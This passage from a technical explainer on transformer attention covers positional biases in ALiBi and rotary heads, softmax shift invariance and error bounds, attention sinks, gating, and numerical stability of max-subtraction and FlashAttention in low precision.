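The slope m is fixed for each head before training, so the positional part is known from the model's design and an analyst only has to derive the token-pair table. In the toy head without position rows, the scores for A B C are 2, 0 and −1. A slope of 0.5 subtracts 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives 1, −0.5 and −1.

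The penalty is the same for all tokens, so *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* can give the head's purely positional pattern in closed form. With the token scores at zero, each step back multiplies the attention weight by exp(−m), or about 0.61 for a slope m of 0.5. The weight is therefore always greatest at the query position. For a head to attend more to the previous token, the token scores from its query and key vectors must outweigh the penalty.

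### Reading positional preferences from rotary weights

With one table per offset, a rotary head is too large to inspect entry by entry, and recent work looks for summaries. Bento splits the matrix between the two token vectors into a part without position and a remainder:

W_Q R(offset) W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T + W_Q (R(offset) − I) W_K^T

I is the identity matrix. Bento's measure ρ is the squared Frobenius norm of the remainder divided by that of the fixed part, averaged over offsets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length. If ρ is zero, the head's scores are the same at all those offsets for any input. A high ρ shows only that the head's scores could depend on position, since its actual inputs may have little component in the directions where the remainder is large.

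Bento compared ρ with recorded induction behaviour in four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters. In induction, a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Heads with lower ρ tended to score higher on induction, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. This is consistent with induction being a task of matching content at any distance. Bento also claims that a low ρ is necessary for induction, but correlations cannot establish that. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ten strongest induction heads were spread over the lowest 30% of ρ values.

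Li looked for previous-token heads by splitting each pair's rotation into a cosine part and a sine part. When a query and key are computed from the same vector, the cosine part gives equal scores at equal distances forwards and backwards, while the sine part distinguishes the two directions. Li used only the weights to calculate the sine part's share in every head of Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B. This share correlated with recorded attention to the previous token at 0.53, 0.42 and 0.50 respectively. In Llama, the previous-token heads relied mainly on the fast pairs, which turn enough in one step to distinguish neighbouring positions.

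Li also removed the sine part from one head at a time and measured how well the models predicted repeated random sequences. In each model, the largest effect came from a head that ranked first or second for previous-token attention. In Pythia-410m, this removal raised the loss (the prediction error) from 0.52 to 2.24. For between 92% and 99% of heads, including other strong previous-token heads, removing the sine part had almost no effect, perhaps because several heads do the same job. Small models that Li trained with the sine part suppressed from the start still formed previous-token heads, but took about 1.4 times as many steps. A head with a low sine share may therefore still attend to the previous token.

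*TriAttention* predicts a head's preferred distances more directly, by putting the head's average query and average key into the sum of cosines. This works because queries and keys vary little in direction before rotation. In Qwen3-8B, they cluster tightly around their average in about 90% of heads. Over three models, the predicted scores had an average correlation above 0.5 with the actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The averages came from running the models on calibration text, so the predictions don't come from the weights alone. In the first layer, an analyst could instead calculate the averages from the token embeddings, given only how often each token occurs.

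## How softmax turns scores into attention weights

Softmax divides the exponential of each attention score by the sum of the exponentials for all visible positions in its row. If Z_i stands for this sum, the softmax denominator, the attention weight is

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Z_i

In the worked example from the previous section, the query from C at position 2 in the text A B C has scores of 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47. The attention weights are therefore 0.705 for A, 0.260 for B and 0.035 for C itself.

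If a second A replaces B, the first A still scores 3, but the second A scores 5, as A did at that position in the text B A C. The exponentials are 20.09, 148.41 and 1, and the denominator rises to 169.50. The first A's attention weight is now only 0.119, although its token, its position and the query are unchanged. The second A receives 0.876 and C receives 0.006.

An analyst can therefore tabulate scores for pairs of tokens, but not attention weights.

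### What the parameters determine

Dividing one attention weight by another from the same row cancels the denominator:

A_ij / A_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik)

In both texts, the first A receives exp(3 − 0), or about 20.1, times as much attention as C. In the first layer, this ratio depends only on the query, the two keys and the positions of all three, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing the rest of the text. The difference between the logarithms of two recorded attention weights in a row equals the difference between their scores, so an analyst can also recover every score in that row from a recorded pattern, up to one unknown additive constant.

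The ratio also limits how large a single weight can be. A query position always sees itself, so the weight it gives to another position j is at most

1 / (1 + exp(s_ii − s_ij))

For the query C and the first A, this upper limit is 0.953, whichever token is at position 1. If A scored 3 points less than C instead of 3 points more, the limit would be 0.047, and the analyst could rule out strong attention to A from the parameters alone.

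With so few tokens, only three texts have A at position 0 and C at position 2, so the exact range is easy to find. The first A receives an attention weight of 0.119 in A A C, 0.705 in A B C and 0.844 in A C C. A real vocabulary allows far too many texts to list, but the score tables still show which tokens would compete most strongly for attention.

### Constants along a row

Adding the same number c to every score in a row multiplies each exponential, and therefore the denominator, by exp(c). The factor cancels, so the attention weights do not change. Implementations use this property, called shift invariance, when they subtract the largest score in a row before exponentiating.

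Softmax cancels any part of the score that is the same for all key positions. Suppose a model adds a bias vector b_K to every key. The score gains the term q_i · b_K / √d_head, which depends on the query but not on the key position, so it has no effect on the attention weights. A bias added to the query does matter, because its dot product can differ from key to key. The key bias also matters in rotary models that add it before the rotation, because its contribution to the score then varies with the key's position.

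The average position vector on the key side also cancels in the softmax. In the worked example, the previous section moved an average contribution of 1 from the positions into the tokens, which left the scores unchanged at 3, 2 and 0. Deleting that contribution instead changes the scores to 2, 1 and −1, but the attention weights are still 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

Elhage and colleagues warn against comparing scores for different query tokens because softmax is shift-invariant. In the toy score table, adding 10 to every score in the row for the query token "the" would raise its score for "cat" from 1 to 11, far above the 2 that "sat" has, but would not change how "the" spreads its attention.

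The analyst can make rows comparable by subtracting each row's average from all its entries, or by comparing the difference between the same two key tokens in each row. The first method doesn't require the full table, because a row's average is the dot product of its query vector with the average key vector, divided by √d_head. Subtracting the average key from all key vectors therefore centres every row at once. A centred score of 2 means the key's exponential is exp(2), or about 7.4, times the geometric mean of the exponentials in its row.

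Centring requires choosing which average to subtract. A plain average counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so thousands of rare tokens can dominate it. An average weighted by frequency describes ordinary text better. Query tokens can rank differently depending on which average is used. Taking the difference between the scores of two specific key tokens avoids the choice, but it describes only those two tokens.

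### How errors in scores carry over

Derived scores are often approximate, for example because the analyst has left out a small term. If every score in a row is off by at most e, the exponential of each score is off by a factor of at most exp(e), and so is their sum in the denominator. These two errors compound when they go in opposite directions, so each attention weight is off by a factor of at most exp(2e). That factor is about 1.02 for an error of 0.01, 1.22 for 0.1 and 7.4 for 1.

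The factor comes close to this limit only for small weights. For large weights, the odds give a tighter limit. The odds are the weight divided by the rest of the row's attention, and they also change by a factor of at most exp(2e). The weight of 0.705 has odds of 2.39. With an error of 0.1, the odds stay between 1.96 and 2.92, so the weight stays between 0.662 and 0.745.

If each score in a row is off by at most e, the share of attention that ends up in the wrong place is at most e/2, or 5% for an error of 0.1. (This share is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights.) For a group of keys with a combined weight of p, the worst case raises all their scores by e and lowers all the others by e. For small errors, this changes p by about 2e × p(1 − p), which peaks at e/2 when p is one half. *Numerical stability analysis of large language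 models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same dependence from softmax's derivatives. Errors have less effect when a single key has nearly all the attention, so at a weight of 0.99, an error of 0.1 moves only about 0.2% of the attention.

These limits apply to absolute errors, so large scores need greater relative accuracy. An error of 0.1% in a score of 1,000 is an error of 1, enough to change a weight by a factor of up to 7.4. In an example from Budzinskiy and colleagues, two equal scores each have a weight of 0.5. If one score is slightly too high and the other too low by the same percentage, the weights approach 1 and 0 as the scores grow.

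### Why attention flattens in long texts

Every visible position adds a positive amount to the denominator, so attention tends to spread out as a text gets longer. Suppose a row has n scores and the highest is at most D above the lowest. Relative to the exponential of the highest score, each of the other n − 1 exponentials is at least exp(−D). The largest attention weight is therefore at most

1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−D))

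| Span of scores D | 10 positions | 100 positions | 1,000 positions | 100,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.600 | 0.129 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.996 | 0.957 | 0.181 |

A head with a span of 5 can thus concentrate on one of ten positions, but not on one of a thousand. To give a single position a weight of 0.9, a head must have a span of at least 9.1 for 1,000 positions and 16.0 for a million. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the required span. In the first layer, the analyst can calculate a head's largest possible span from the score tables and use it to find a length beyond which the head can't focus on a single position.

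Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this flattening is unavoidable in a broad class of transformers. With a finite vocabulary, the vectors entering each layer stay within fixed limits however long the text is. The scores therefore do too, so every attention weight must eventually fall towards zero as tokens are added. They also trained a model with one head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head attended sharply to the right item at the set sizes used in training, but its attention gradually spread out as they doubled the size.

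The span determines how soon this matters. Veličković and colleagues measured the spans of the attention heads in Google's Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.69, and the range was 2.28 to 14.78. At that length, a head with the average span could give any one position at most 7% of its attention, while the head with the widest span could give one position up to 99.8%. The average span is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can still pick out a single token.

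The proof does not cover ALiBi, because ALiBi's penalty grows with distance without limit. With a slope of 0.5 and all token scores at zero, the query position gives at least 39% of its attention to itself, however long the text. This happens because distant tokens get almost no weight, so it does not help a head that has to attend to one of them.

Training could in principle widen the span further. But scores come from dot products, so a wider span needs larger query and key matrices or longer residual stream vectors, and layer normalisation limits the length of the vectors. Veličković and colleagues add that large parameters encourage overfitting and make the wrong item more likely to get the highest score. For that reason they advise against making a trained model attend only to its top-scoring position.

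### Rescaling the scores

The usual remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Take a row in which one key leads n − 1 equal rivals by a gap of g, and multiply the scores by β. The leading key's weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−βg))

For this weight to stay the same, β must grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. Two practical methods follow this rule, according to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026). SSMax multiplies scores by log n and a number learned for each head, and the Qwen models multiply them by roughly log n / log n_train once a text exceeds the training length n_train. Another method, YaRN, in effect uses the square of log n. In theories that treat scores as random draws from a bell curve, β needs to grow only in proportion to the square root of log n.

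The rules differ because they assume different distributions of scores. When one key scores higher than many others that are tied, the number of tied keys grows with n while the gap stays fixed. When the scores follow a bell curve, only a few keys score close to the highest, and *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds that the gaps between these top scores shrink in proportion to 1/√(log n). Multiplying the scores by √(log n) offsets this shrinkage.

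Hayase and Karakida combine these cases in one formula. N(t) is the number of keys, including the top one, that score within t of the highest score. The critical factor is the largest value of log N(t) / t over all positive t. If β grows more slowly than this, softmax fails to separate the leading keys, and if β grows faster, one key receives all the attention. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also finds that the right factor depends on how dense the keys are around the query, not on the context as a whole.

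No single rule was best in experiments. Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens and varied the power of log n. The model predicted text best at powers of about 2 to 2.5. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model with a separate learned factor for each position, the setup that originally motivated SSMax. The learned factors followed log n raised to a power of only 0.4 to 0.5.

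The length bound shows why one rule can't suit every head. Going from 8,192 to 32,768 positions lowers the largest possible weight unless the span grows by at least log 4, or about 1.39. Multiplying the span by the ratio of the logarithms, about 1.15, adds enough to a span of 10 (1.54) but not to a span of 5 (0.77). Multiplying by the square of the ratio adds enough to the span of 5 (1.66), but it adds 3.31 to the span of 10, more than twice the required increase.

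Rescaling preserves shift invariance, but it also changes the ratio of two attention weights to exp(β(s_ij − s_ik)). Because β depends on the length of the text, an analyst needs that length as well as the query and the two keys to derive the ratio.

### Attention sinks

Attention weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head must always attend to something, even though many heads respond to a particular kind of token and have nothing useful to add elsewhere. In most trained transformers, much of this unneeded attention goes to the first position, which researchers call an attention sink. Qwen researchers Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that in a model without special measures to prevent this, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer.

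A sink keeps the head's output small because the first position usually has a short value vector. The head's output is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, so giving nearly all the weight to a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The length bound also applies to sinks. If the other positions all score the same, a sink must score about 11.5 higher than them to take 99% of the attention among 1,000 positions.

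One such head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this behaviour into a simple task. Each sequence contains one trigger token, where the model must return the average of the tokens after the start marker, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must return zero.

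Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer softmax model can do this with vanishing error only if it puts nearly all its attention on the opening marker at every position except the trigger. To return zero, the model must either give the other tokens almost no weight or use a value matrix that maps them to zero, which would erase the information it needs at the trigger. In models with several layers, at least one layer must form a sink at some position.

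The model can do the same task without a sink if it uses ReLU instead of softmax. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the model then divides the scores by the number of positions instead of by their sum. All the weights in a row can therefore be zero. Ran-Milo trained both kinds of model, and sinks formed only with softmax.

Language models trained on ordinary text give more direct evidence. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports models of about 60 million parameters that differ in how they compute attention weights. It counts the heads that give more than 30% of their attention to the first token on average. (For weights that do not sum to 1, it first divides them by their sum.)

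| Attention weights | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid of each score | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid of each score, divided by the row's sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |

The sigmoid function turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Sinks nearly disappeared with the plain sigmoid and returned when the weights had to sum to 1, so normalisation causes them, not the exponential function. In the last model, 73.34% of heads had a sink at the extra key instead of the first token. Replacing this key's zero value vector with a large fixed one moved the sinks back to the first token. This supports the explanation that heads use sinks to avoid adding anything.

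Normalisation alone does not guarantee a sink. In the same experiments, sinks appeared only after effective training on enough data. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, removed almost all of the sink by changing the training objective alone, though their models had only about a million parameters. This fits Ran-Milo's argument, since a sink is useful only if the task sometimes requires a head to do nothing. Sinks also form differently in different models. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, trace GPT-2's sink to a combination of components, none of which is essential for sinks in general.

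Sinks make attention patterns harder to read because the weights of the other positions can be tiny. These weights are easier to compare after dividing each by their sum. If the first token is the sink and gets 0.9 of the attention, a token with a weight of 0.06 gets 60% of the remaining 0.1. The division preserves the ratios between the remaining weights, so it gives exactly the pattern that softmax would produce from the same scores without the sink.

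### Alternatives to plain softmax

Unnormalised attention removes the cause of sinks, but few large language models use it. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) cites earlier studies in which softmax generally trained more stably and performed better than unnormalised alternatives, and proposes keeping softmax and rescaling each head's output. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, notes that alternatives to softmax need specialised code and do not work with fast attention software such as FlashAttention.

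A smaller change adds a learned number b for each head to the softmax denominator:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Z_i)

The extra term works like a key with a fixed score and no value, so the attention weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1. OpenAI introduced it in its gpt-oss models in 2025, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same design in a model where many layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. The term greatly improved that model's performance, which matched or exceeded that of models whose layers all attend to the whole text.

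*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to computing ordinary softmax and then multiplying the whole row by one number:

Z_i / (exp(b) + Z_i) = sigmoid(log Z_i − b)

With b = 2, the scores 3, 2 and 0 give weights of 0.560, 0.206 and 0.028, which sum to 0.794. The ratios between the weights are the same as before, but shift invariance no longer holds. Subtracting 2 from every score lowers the weights to 0.242, 0.089 and 0.012, because the scores are lower relative to b. An analyst who derives attention for such a model must therefore keep the key bias and every other term that ordinary softmax would remove.

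The learned term does not always replace the first-token sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found sinks in gpt-oss, particularly in its middle layers, and suggests that the model keeps using the first token as a source of constant information because the learned term has no value vector to supply it. But the extra key in the 60-million-parameter models had no value either, and it absorbed all the first-token sinks. The difference may instead be that the extra key's score could vary with the query, whereas b is the same for every query, but nobody has tested which explanation is right.

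The other main approach is gating. Qiu and colleagues left softmax unchanged but multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the residual stream at the query position. A head can then add almost nothing without needing a sink. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in the layer with the strongest sink it fell from 83% to 4%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.026 to 5.761 in models with 15 billion parameters. A simpler gate with one number per head and position reached a perplexity of 5.792 and added only 1.6 million parameters.

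The gate's effect on sinks also depends on its input. In the experiments of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), gates computed from the current residual stream eliminated sinks when each head had its own gate. Gates that depended only on the token's embedding or its position left strong sinks in place. Those gates could not respond to what earlier layers had computed from the text.

Gating leaves the attention pattern as easy to derive as before, since its rows still sum to 1 and depend only on the scores. But a large attention weight no longer means that the head adds much to the residual stream. The gate's effect can also differ between entries of the output (*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, 2026), so a single correction to each attention weight cannot always account for it. In the first layer, an analyst can calculate the gate from the query position's token and position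 vector.

By 2026, large models used gating. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 replace softmax attention with a running summary of fixed size, and the other 24 use gated attention over the whole text. Published measurements of sinks under gating stop at 128,000 tokens, and the Kimi K3 report does not include any. In Rizwan and colleagues' own small models, gating did not reduce sinks as it had in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Those models have about a million parameters, so the results can't show whether gating reduces sinks in a model more than a million times larger. Rizwan and colleagues have set the measurements and pass marks for a test of Kimi K3 itself but have not yet run it.

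## Subtracting the maximum and the limits of computer arithmetic

A computer can store numbers only up to a fixed limit, and exponentials reach it quickly. In 16-bit floating point (fp16), the largest number is 65,504, so the exponential of any score above about 11.1 overflows, meaning the computer replaces it with infinity. In 32-bit floating point (fp32), this happens for scores above about 88.7.

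Adding 1,000 to each of the scores 3, 2 and 0 from the previous section gives a row with the scores 1003, 1002 and 1000. The attention weights should still be 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. But exp(1000) is about 10^434, and the largest finite fp32 number is about 3.4 × 10^38, so all three exponentials become infinity, as does their sum. Dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), the marker for an undefined result.

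Very low scores can also fail. Their exponentials round to zero, and if this happens to a whole row, the last step divides zero by zero, which also gives NaN. In *DeepStability*, Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le (2022) ran plain softmax in fp32 on the inputs 10, 100 and 1,000 and got 0, NaN and NaN. Three negative inputs, the highest of them −1,000, gave three NaNs.

Any calculation that uses a NaN normally returns another NaN, so a single one can spread through a whole model. An overflow in the sum alone is harder to notice because it produces no NaN. In fp16, a thousand positions that each score 5 have exponentials of about 148, which are well within the limit, but their sum of about 148,000 overflows to infinity. Each weight is then 148 divided by infinity, which is 0, so the row sums to 0 instead of 1.

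The limits depend on the number format. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with the range of fp32 but far fewer digits, and it is now standard in training large models. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, list the properties that matter for softmax:

| Format | Exponential overflows above | Exponential rounds to zero below about | Largest relative rounding error, u |
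|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 11.1 | −17 | 4.9 × 10^−4 |
| bfloat16 | 88.7 | −92 | 3.9 × 10^−3 |
| fp32 | 88.7 | −103 | 6.0 × 10^−8 |
| fp64 | 710 | −744 | 1.1 × 10^−16 |

### The remedy step by step

The standard remedy is to subtract each row's largest score from every score in that row before exponentiating. The table below shows this calculation for both rows of scores. Each row also has a fourth position, which the causal mask must hide because it comes after the query position.

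| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 2, 0, 6 | 1003, 1002, 1000, 1006 |
| Mask | 3, 2, 0, −∞ | 1003, 1002, 1000, −∞ |
| Find the row maximum | 3 | 1003 |
| Subtract it | 0, −1, −3, −∞ | 0, −1, −3, −∞ |
| Exponentiate | 1, 0.368, 0.050, 0 | 1, 0.368, 0.050, 0 |
| Sum | 1.418 | 1.418 |
| Divide | 0.705, 0.260, 0.035, 0 | 0.705, 0.260, 0.035, 0 |

The two rows are identical once each row's maximum is subtracted. Adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change its softmax, so the subtraction leaves the exact answer the same, but the computer can't calculate the second row without it.

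Subtracting the maximum makes the largest exponential exp(0) = 1 and all others at most 1, so none can overflow. The sum is also at least 1, so the last step never divides by zero. Subtracting the row's average would also keep the sum at 1 or more, but it would not prevent overflow. In a row with one score of 100 and 99 scores of zero, the average is 1, and exp(99) overflows in fp32.

The same trick gives the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which numerical analysts call the log-sum-exp. With m for the row maximum,

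L = m + log(sum of exp(s_j − m))

L is about 3.349 (3 + log 1.418) for the first row and about 1003.349 for the second. L always lies between m and m + log n, where n is the number of visible positions. Each attention weight is exp(s_j − L), so a program that has stored L can recompute any weight in the row from its score alone, without a division.

Blanchard and colleagues recommend dividing instead, because the formula with L is less accurate when scores are large. Near 1,003, neighbouring fp32 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding L can change every weight in the row by 0.003%, about 500 times the rounding error of a single fp32 operation.

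### What the subtraction leaves unchanged

Subtracting the maximum leaves an attention pattern just as sharp. The top position gets 0.705 with or without the subtraction. Flattening the row would require shrinking the gaps between scores, for example by dividing every score by 2.

Subtracting the maximum does not limit how large scores grow during training. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, measured typical scores above 50,000 in one layer of a model, even though the attention software subtracted the maximum in every row. Developers instead limit this growth with methods such as normalising queries and keys or rescaling W_Q and W_K during training.

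Small weights can still round to zero after the maximum is subtracted. The inputs 10, 100 and 1,000 from Kloberdanz and colleagues' test give weights of 0, 0 and 1. The true second weight is about 10^−391, which is too small even for fp64. In fp16, a position that scores more than about 17 below the maximum gets a weight of exactly zero.

These zeros hardly affect the head's output, but they can cause problems in analysis and training. The analyst can normally recover score differences from the logarithms of recorded weights, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the score of a position with zero recorded weight is lost. Training code that divides by a softmax output can also fail. Kloberdanz and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with plain softmax in its last layer, and its parameters became NaN after a couple of passes through the data. They trace this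 to a class probability that had rounded to zero, causing a division of zero by zero. They blame the unstable formula, but subtracting the maximum would not necessarily have kept that probability above zero.

Subtracting the maximum also cannot restore digits that rounding has already removed. Between 512 and 1024, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4. If a program stores 1003, 1002 and 1000 in this format, they become 1004, 1000 and 1000. Subtracting the maximum then gives 0, −4 and −4, so the attention weights are 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018.

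### What rounding does to accuracy

Subtracting nearly equal numbers can magnify rounding errors, so max-subtraction might have made softmax less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues calculated how large the error can become if every operation has a relative error of at most u. For plain softmax without overflow, the relative error of each attention weight is at most about

(n + 3) × u

The sum contributes n + 1 of these units, and the exponential and the division contribute one each. For softmax with max-subtraction, the limit is about

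(n + 2 + 2(max − min)) × u

where max and min are the highest and lowest scores in the row. The extra term arises because the difference s_j − m has a relative error of up to u, so a difference of −10 can be off by 10u. As the previous section showed, errors in the scores can affect both the numerator and the denominator, hence the factor of 2.

For 1,000 positions and scores that span 10, the limits are 1,003u and 1,022u, both about 0.006% in fp32. A wide range of scores could in principle dominate the second limit, but positions with scores far below the maximum contribute little to the sum because their exponentials are tiny. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the subtraction causes essentially no loss of accuracy.

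They tested this on 2,500 sets of ten scores from a network that classifies handwritten digits. The scores ranged from about −19 to 20. In fp16, the plain log-sum-exp overflowed for 475 sets and the shifted version for none. In 1,863 of the other 2,025 sets, the two versions had exactly the same error.

Both limits grow with the number of positions, and in fp16 they exceed 100% at about 2,000 positions. Errors this large can occur when all the scores in a row are tied. After max-subtraction every exponential is 1, and a program that adds them one by one in fp16 stops increasing the sum at 2,048, because fp16 cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. With 4,096 tied positions, the weights would add up to 2 instead of 1. Attention software therefore usually keeps the sum in fp32.

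For most rows, the actual error is far below these limits. Rounding errors partly cancel, so n can usually be replaced by a small multiple of its square root. Budzinskiy and colleagues add that in most trained language models a few positions hold nearly all the attention. The exponentials of the remaining positions are so small that adding them doesn't change the rounded sum, so the only error they cause is the loss of their own tiny values.

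In their example, a row has a million positions, but only 100 have exponentials large enough to matter. The general limit on the rounding error in fp32 is about 6%, while the limit for this row is about 140u, or 0.0008%. The argument for the smaller limit requires the highest score to come early in the sum. An attention sink at the first position ensures this. For heads that attend mostly to recent tokens, the program can add in reverse order.

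Budzinskiy and colleagues also correct a remark by Blanchard and colleagues, who wrote that subtracting the maximum leaves softmax's sensitivity to input errors unchanged. After the subtraction, softmax exponentiates differences between scores. An error in the maximum enters every difference, so each difference can be off by twice as much as a single score. Budzinskiy and colleagues account for this and for the weight of the top position, and prove that the subtraction makes the sensitivity at most four times as high. The factor approaches four for long rows of equal scores and one for rows in which a single position has nearly all the attention.

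The factor of four is an upper limit derived by treating the errors in the differences as unrelated. If the errors are already in the scores and the remaining arithmetic is exact, an error in the maximum shifts every difference in the row by the same amount and cancels, so plain and shifted softmax return identical weights. The correction therefore matters for proving worst-case limits but is no reason to avoid the subtraction.

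### The running maximum in fused attention kernels

The steps so far require computing all the scores in a row before taking the first exponential. For a text of 100,000 positions, one head's full table of scores has 10 billion entries and takes up 40 gigabytes in fp32. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention are programs for graphics processors that avoid storing this table. They read the keys and values in blocks and combine all the steps of attention in one pass.

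A kernel of this kind keeps three quantities for each query position: the highest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted sum of value vectors so far (o). They start at −∞, 0 and 0. For each new block of keys, the kernel updates them as follows:

m′ = max(m, highest score in the block)

ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) × ℓ + sum of exp(s_j − m′)

o′ = exp(m − m′) × o + sum of exp(s_j − m′) × v_j

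Here v_j is the value vector at key position j, and the sums run over the block. Multiplying the old terms by exp(m − m′) changes their factor exp(s − m) to exp(s − m′), so they use the new maximum too. After the last block, o / ℓ is the head's output before W_O, and m + log ℓ is the log-sum-exp.

If the kernel reads the second row from the worked example backwards, one score at a time, the sum develops like this:

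| Score read | Running maximum | Factor for the old sum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1002 | 1002 | exp(−2) = 0.135 | 0.135 × 1 + 1 = 1.135 |
| 1003 | 1003 | exp(−1) = 0.368 | 0.368 × 1.135 + 1 = 1.418 |

The result is the same 1.418 as before. The order and the block size make no difference in exact arithmetic, but they change how the sums round. A fused kernel never stores the attention pattern, so a researcher who wants to record it has to use a slower implementation or recompute the weights from the queries and keys. The recorded attention may therefore differ slightly from the attention the model used in normal operation.

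### Training failures in low precision

For more than two years, users reported that training GPT-2 in bfloat16 with FlashAttention could fail suddenly after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure in a 12-layer model. To test whether the running update was the cause, they set the block size to the full length of the text, which leaves nothing to update, and training still failed.

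They traced the failure to the weighted sum of value vectors in one layer. When several keys tie for the row maximum, subtracting the maximum gives each of them an exponential of exactly 1, so the kernel adds their value vectors without scaling them down. In some entries, nearly all these values were negative, and their sums tended to round away from zero. For example, −4.704 became −4.719. The resulting error in the gradients pointed in a similar direction at every step, so it accumulated until the loss exploded. Computing only this weighted sum in fp32 prevented the failure.

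Qiu and Yao also tried a fix that relies on being free to subtract any constant. When a row's maximum is positive and occurs more than once, they subtract a multiple of it, such as twice the maximum, so that no exponential equals 1. This stabilised GPT-2 small for 600,000 steps, but the exponentials are no longer guaranteed to sum to at least 1. With a tied maximum of 200, subtracting 400 leaves −200, whose exponential is zero in fp32. If every other exponential in the row is also zero, softmax divides zero by zero. When Chen and colleagues tried the released code on another model, this kind of underflow stalled training within the first few billion tokens.

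Chen and colleagues studied a slower failure. They trained a model with 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, using bfloat16 and FlashAttention-3. Halfway through, the gradients began to grow, eventually a thousandfold. The loss never recovered, although no NaN appeared.

Part of the cause was a shortcut in the max-subtraction. To save an instruction, the kernel scales each score and subtracts the scaled maximum in a single operation with one rounding. But it has already rounded the scaled maximum separately, so the highest score does not become exactly zero. For scores of around 50,000, it can be off by a few thousandths. Developers had known about this since a report of NaNs in 2024, but they treated it as a problem of extreme inputs. FlashAttention-2 received a fix that is off by default, and FlashAttention-3 received none.

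Subtracting before scaling stopped the gradients from exploding, but they were still inaccurate. On inputs saved from the two worst layers, the median error in the gradient for the queries fell from 773% to 219% of the gradient's correct size. The rest of the error came from the backward pass, which computes gradients. The gradients for the scores in a row must sum to zero, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Rounding these gradients to bfloat16 leaves a small nonzero sum, which can exceed the true gradient when multiplied by the average key. Chen and colleagues restored the zero sum with a correction that made training steps 4.7% slower.

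| Attention computation | Typical score in layer 11 after 33.6 billion tokens | Final loss compared with fp32 attention |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 51,057 | 0.2 higher |
| With subtraction before scaling | 49,158 | 0.01 to 0.02 higher |
| With zero-sum correction as well | 7 | Same |
| fp32 attention | 7 | Same (reference) |

The second row shows that a stable run can still have badly wrong gradients and enormous scores. Both studies found problems in how software carries out max-subtraction, but neither found a fault in the running-maximum rule. The evidence comes from GPT-2 models and one 450-million-parameter model, so it is unclear how often the same errors occur in larger models. As a precaution, the makers of Kimi K3 kept the attention output in fp32 during training, according to Chen and colleagues.

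### Mistakes in deriving patterns

An analyst who turns derived scores into attention patterns has to program these steps, and several mistakes produce plausible results.

One mistake is to subtract the maximum of the whole table instead of each row's own maximum. In most numerical libraries, this happens if the programmer calls the maximum function without specifying a dimension. If a table contains both example rows, subtracting its maximum of 1003 from the scores 3, 2 and 0 leaves about −1,000 in every entry. Their exponentials all round to zero, so softmax divides zero by zero. Rows whose largest score is less than about 100 below the table's maximum still come out right in fp32, so a test on a few similar rows may not reveal the mistake.

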